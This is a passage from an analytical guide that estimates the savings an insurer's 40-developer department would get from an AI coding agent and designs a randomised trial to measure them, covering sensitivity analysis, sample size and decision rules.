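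To find the suitable share, two senior developers separately read the last 100 finished jobs and mark those that, like the vendor's, have a clear request and existing tests. The jobs they both marked took 40% of the coding hours, and the jobs at least one of them marked took 80%. The insurer uses these as its low and high values and 60% as the middle. It assumes no saving on other jobs, which is probably a little pessimistic.

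The hidden work is writing fuller requests, preparing tests and commenting on the agent's first attempts. In the 20 jobs, this took 10% as long as the coding normally would have. It could reach 20% in old parts of the claims system that have no tests, or fall to 5% once people can reuse their instructions.

The insurer's maintainers accepted 15 of the 20 changes after one round of comments. With so few changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. When they reject a change, a developer does the job the old way and the preparation is wasted.

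The vendor compared its agent with developers who had no AI, but the insurer's developers already use autocomplete and would need about 80 minutes for one of the vendor's 100-minute jobs. The 50 minutes with the agent include about 10 in which the developer can do something else, so the developer's own time falls from 80 minutes to 40. This 50% saving matches the vendor's figure only by coincidence. The low estimate is 25%, because experts have less to gain. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises the field experiments with Copilot as finding little or no speed-up among senior developers who knew their code. The high estimate is 70%, for an agent that needs little attention.

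The next step is to estimate the effect on delivery. According to the insurer's timesheets, coding takes 30% of its developers' time, in the middle of the 25% to 35% that Dubach (2026) gives for software development generally. The other 700 hours in every 1,000 include 150 hours of reviewing colleagues' code. If reviews take 20% longer, that adds 30 hours. This is a real risk. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers in which review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than the gains. But an agent can also help with testing and releases, which might save 70 hours. The middle value assumes these effects cancel out.

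With the middle values, the saving is 300 × 0.6 × (0.75 × 0.5 − 0.1) − 0, or about 50 hours.

The saving will also change during the year. If a new model makes people 1.8 times as fast, as in METR's fixed-task pilot, the developer's 40 minutes fall to 22 and the saving rises to about 80 hours. In the middle case, the staff save nothing in the first quarter while they learn, 50 hours in the second, and 80 in each of the last two, after a better model arrives. The average is 52 hours. In the low case, half the staff stop using the agent. In the high case, the better model is available from the start and nobody needs time to learn.

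| Per 1,000 hours of developers' time | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding hours | 250 | 300 | 350 |
| Share of coding hours spent on suitable jobs | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Hidden work, as a share of normal coding time | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Changes accepted | 53% | 75% | 89% |
| Developer's time saved on an accepted change | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Change in other hours | 30 more | None | 70 fewer |
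| Hours saved with the current model | −37 | 50 | 230 |
| Hours saved, averaged over the first year | −18 | 52 | 264 |
| Gain in finished work | −2% | 5.5% | 36% |

In the middle case, the agent saves about as many hours as two of the 40 developers work. In the low case, using the agent wastes developers' time, so it helps when they give up on it.

Even if the vendor's claim were literally true, the gain in finished work would be only 18%, because coding takes 30% of the time.

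### Which assumption matters most

The range from −2% to 36% is too wide to be much use, because each end requires every assumption to be at its low or high value at once. The next table starts from the saving of 50 hours and changes one assumption at a time, leaving the others at their middle values.

| Assumption changed | Hours saved at its low value | Hours saved at its high value |
|---|---|---|
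| Coding share of all work | 41 | 58 |
| Task mix | 33 | 66 |
| Hidden work | 32 | 59 |
| Acceptance | 30 | 62 |
| Baseline | 16 | 77 |
| Other hours | 20 | 120 |
| Changes during the year | 25 | 80 |

The effect on work other than coding changes the estimate most, and the vendor's demonstration provides no evidence about it. The baseline has the second-largest effect, but it matters just as much to the decision to buy, because the low value of either input is enough by itself to bring the saving down to the break-even point of 20 hours. No other input's low value does this, so the insurer should measure these two first rather than argue about whether the agent really resolves 80% of the benchmark issues.

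The insurer can also use the table to roughly combine the uncertainties. It squares the seven drops from 50 hours, adds the squares and takes the square root, which gives a combined drop of 61 hours. The same calculation for the rises gives 84. The saving then ranges from −11 to 134 hours, a gain of between −1% and 15%. This method assumes that the errors are independent, but they won't be entirely independent. For example, a department with few tests will probably have more hidden work, more rejected changes and slower reviews, so the real range is somewhat wider.

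### Why borrowed discounts are only a starting point

Instead of testing the agent on 20 jobs, the insurer could have adjusted the benchmark score using METR's study of whether maintainers would merge patches. But it would have had to choose between two ways of applying the result. About half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge, which would reduce a score of 80% to 40%. The adjusted acceptance rate was also about 24 points below the test score, which would reduce 80% to 56%. Both fit the older models in the study fairly well, but they give quite different forecasts for a new one. The insurer's own figure of 75% is higher than either, partly because its developers could comment on the agent's first attempt.

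A single trial may not even be a good guide to other trials of the same tools. METR found a 19% increase in task time in early 2025. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimated that, if repeated trials varied as much as medical and economic trials do, a repeat could plausibly have found anything from 55% less time to 193% more, even with no further progress in AI. The range depends heavily on that assumption, but multiplying every forecast of task time by 1.19 would still be a mistake.

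Multiplying several discounts can also count the same loss twice. Suppose the insurer starts with the vendor's 50% saving and multiplies it by 0.6 for task mix and 0.75 for acceptance. It then multiplies by 0.2 because the gain in companies was about a fifth of the gain in the first Copilot trial. The result is a saving of 4.5% of coding time, compared with 16.5% in the insurer's own calculation. The gain in companies was smaller partly because company work includes less suitable tasks and faces stricter reviewers, and the first two discounts already account for both.

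The same problem affects review time. Part of the extra time firms spend on reviews comes from changes that need a second attempt. If the insurer has already counted the time its developers spend commenting on those attempts as hidden work, only the rest of the increase belongs under other hours. The simplest safeguard is to write down each loss in hours, state whose hours they are, and enter them only once.

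Results for whole firms already include most of these losses, so they work better as a check on the final estimate than as another discount. Chen and Stratton ruled out a rise of more than 12% in firms' output after the firms adopted agents. The insurer's middle forecast of 5.5% is well below that limit. A forecast of 25% could still be right for a newer agent, but the insurer would need a specific reason to expect it.

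### Designing a local trial

A trial on the insurer's own work can replace several of these guesses. In *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, Shore (2026) proposes a design, based on METR's first trial, that compares the jobs each person does with AI to those they do without it.

The developers first list their jobs, split them into pieces and estimate how long each piece will take. A random draw then decides which jobs get the agent. The order matters because developers who already expect to use AI for a job may give lower estimates, and those who can choose may save the easiest jobs for the agent. The list also limits the comparison to work the insurer already wanted. METR distinguishes the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value. These can differ greatly when people use AI for jobs they would not have done before.

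Managers shouldn't turn the estimates into deadlines. Shore plotted 112 tasks from the development of the video game Star Citizen and found that nearly a fifth took exactly as long as estimated. He reads this as a sign that work grows to fill the time allowed. If that happened in the trial, the time the agent saved wouldn't appear in the records.

Jobs done with the agent should alternate with jobs done without it over the same weeks. Companies often simplify their procedures when they introduce AI, and in a before-and-after comparison those improvements would be counted as the agent's effect. Shore recommends making the same improvements to the work done without AI, and letting people practise both ways of working before the trial starts.

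Both groups of jobs must meet the same standard, because a difference in quality, or in how many tests people write, can make either method look faster. Reviewers can use one checklist for both groups and, where possible, review the changes without knowing which ones the agent wrote.

The measured time should include every hour that anyone spends on a job, including writing the request and checking, reviewing and redoing the result. The merge rate would be a poor substitute because it may have little room to rise, as in Hua's study.

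The insurer should also keep the agent's version fixed, or at least record it. The software around a model, called the harness, controls what input the model gets and which tools it can use, and companies update it often. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Baltes and Treude, 2026) cites a comparison of 35 releases of one harness with the same model. The tokens used per task rose from about 391,000 to nearly 668,000, but the agent solved no more tasks. Of the 325 published experiments with coding agents that Baltes and Treude examined, only 15 gave the exact version of every harness and only five gave the dates.

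Six months later, someone looks up each change and adds the hours people have since spent repairing it. If the agent's changes needed 30 more hours of repairs per 1,000 hours of work than other changes, the middle saving falls from 50 hours to 20, which is the break-even point.

### How many jobs the trial needs

A few jobs take far longer than the rest, and they can swamp an average. Taking the logarithm of each time reduces this problem, and Shore's data roughly follow the bell curve on that scale. The number of jobs needed in each group is then:

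n ≈ 16σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms and δ is the difference the trial should be able to detect. *Sixteen S-squared Over D-squared* (Lehr, 1992) published the rule for trials with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%.

Suppose σ is 0.8 in the insurer's records. About two thirds of its jobs then take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as the typical one. To detect a speed ratio of 1.2, δ is ln 1.2, or 0.182, and the calculation is:

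n ≈ 16 × 0.64 ÷ 0.0332 ≈ 308

The trial therefore needs about 310 jobs per group. If "a 20% effect" means 20% less time, δ is ln 0.8 and 206 jobs per group are enough. *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* uses this version of the rule. Detecting a speed ratio of 1.1 would take about 1,130 jobs per group.

The required sample size is very sensitive to the values used to calculate it. *Sample size calculations* (2022) took its values for a blood-pressure trial from earlier studies, and the result ranged from 75 to 4,624 participants per group depending on which studies it used. The insurer should therefore calculate σ from its own past jobs.

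The trial can be smaller if the analysis adjusts for the developers' estimates. In METR's first trial, forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times. If the same holds for the logarithms at the insurer, the adjustment removes 36% of the variance, and about 200 jobs per group are enough. Dividing the actual time by the estimate instead removes only about 20% of the variance, if the estimates are as spread out as the actual times.

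A speed ratio of 1.2 is a realistic target here. In the middle forecast, suitable jobs take 180 hours of coding and about 90 hours of review. The agent saves about 50 of those 270 hours, which gives a speed ratio of 1.22. At the break-even saving of 20 hours, the ratio is 1.08. If suitable jobs average four hours of coding, the department does about 230 a month, so 620 jobs take under three months.

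Averaging on a logarithmic scale can understate the total hours saved when the savings come from long jobs, which matters for budgeting. If an agent halves the time for five 20-hour jobs and leaves 95 one-hour jobs unchanged, total hours fall by about a quarter, but the logarithmic average implies a saving of only about 3%. The insurer should report both figures.

Randomising by job can't measure everything either. If the agent's changes fill the review queue, jobs done without the agent will wait longer too, and the comparison will miss the damage. Randomising whole teams that review their own work would capture it, but jobs within a team resemble one another and so provide less information. The required number grows by a factor of:

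1 + (jobs per team − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between teams. With 78 jobs per team and ρ at 0.05, the factor is 4.85, and the trial needs about 1,500 jobs in each group. A department of 40 developers can't complete that many jobs in a reasonable time. It can instead randomise by job and track the length of the review queue separately, but this will give much weaker evidence about the other hours than a trial of whole teams would.

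### Refusals and parallel agents

One developer in METR's second experiment compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber (METR, 2026). The insurer can avoid much of this problem because it doesn't need anyone to give up AI. It is choosing between the new agent and the autocomplete its developers already use, so one group should use the agent and the other the autocomplete.

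Some people may still refuse. The insurer should let them withdraw a job before the draw, but record the job and its estimated hours to show how much work the trial leaves out. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back daunting tasks and also large, open-ended ones that were hard to define for the study.

A job counts in its assigned group even if the developer uses the other tool. Suppose a fifth of the jobs assigned to autocomplete are done with the agent anyway, and the measured speed ratio between the groups is 1.17. Dividing the logarithm of 1.17 by 0.8, the difference in agent use between the groups, and converting back gives a ratio of about 1.22 for using the agent.

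If nearly everyone refuses, the insurer can examine records of what the agent did and estimate how long people would have needed for the same work. METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its own staff to put an upper bound on the gain. An upper bound can at most show that a tool isn't worth its price.

When agents run in parallel, the developer needs to keep different records, because elapsed time overstates the time the developer spends on each job. If interruptions are few, the developer can switch a timer between jobs. If they are frequent, the draw should assign whole weeks to the agent or to autocomplete. For each kind of week, the insurer then adds up the estimated hours of the jobs finished and divides the total by the hours worked. A job that runs into the next week counts toward the week it started, as does the time spent finishing it.

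### Results that should change the decision

The insurer should write down its decision rule before it sees any results. If the trial finds a speed ratio of 1.22 with 310 jobs in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.08 to 1.38. Its lower end reaches the break-even point of 1.08, so the insurer should buy the agent, provided the review queue hasn't grown. If the whole interval is below 1.08, it should keep autocomplete. If the interval extends well to both sides of 1.08, a short contract and more jobs make more sense than a three-year commitment.

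The effect may also differ between groups of workers. If experts work at 0.9 times their old speed and everyone else at 1.4 times, the insurer should buy licences only for everyone else. But to test each group as reliably as the whole, it would need about 310 jobs with the agent and 310 without it per group. It should also choose the groups before the trial, because if it compares 20 groups after seeing the data, one of them will probably look significant by chance.

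A new model is a reason to test again, but the repeat test can cost the insurer less. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating once how long a set of tasks would take without AI, then timing people on them with each new model. Fifty tasks of about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 per model, compared with almost $125,000 a year for the insurer's licences. Each round would need different engineers, because anyone repeating a task would be faster the second time. If the original estimates were all wrong by the same proportion, the insurer could still compare one model with the next, but its figure for the gain over working without AI would be wrong.
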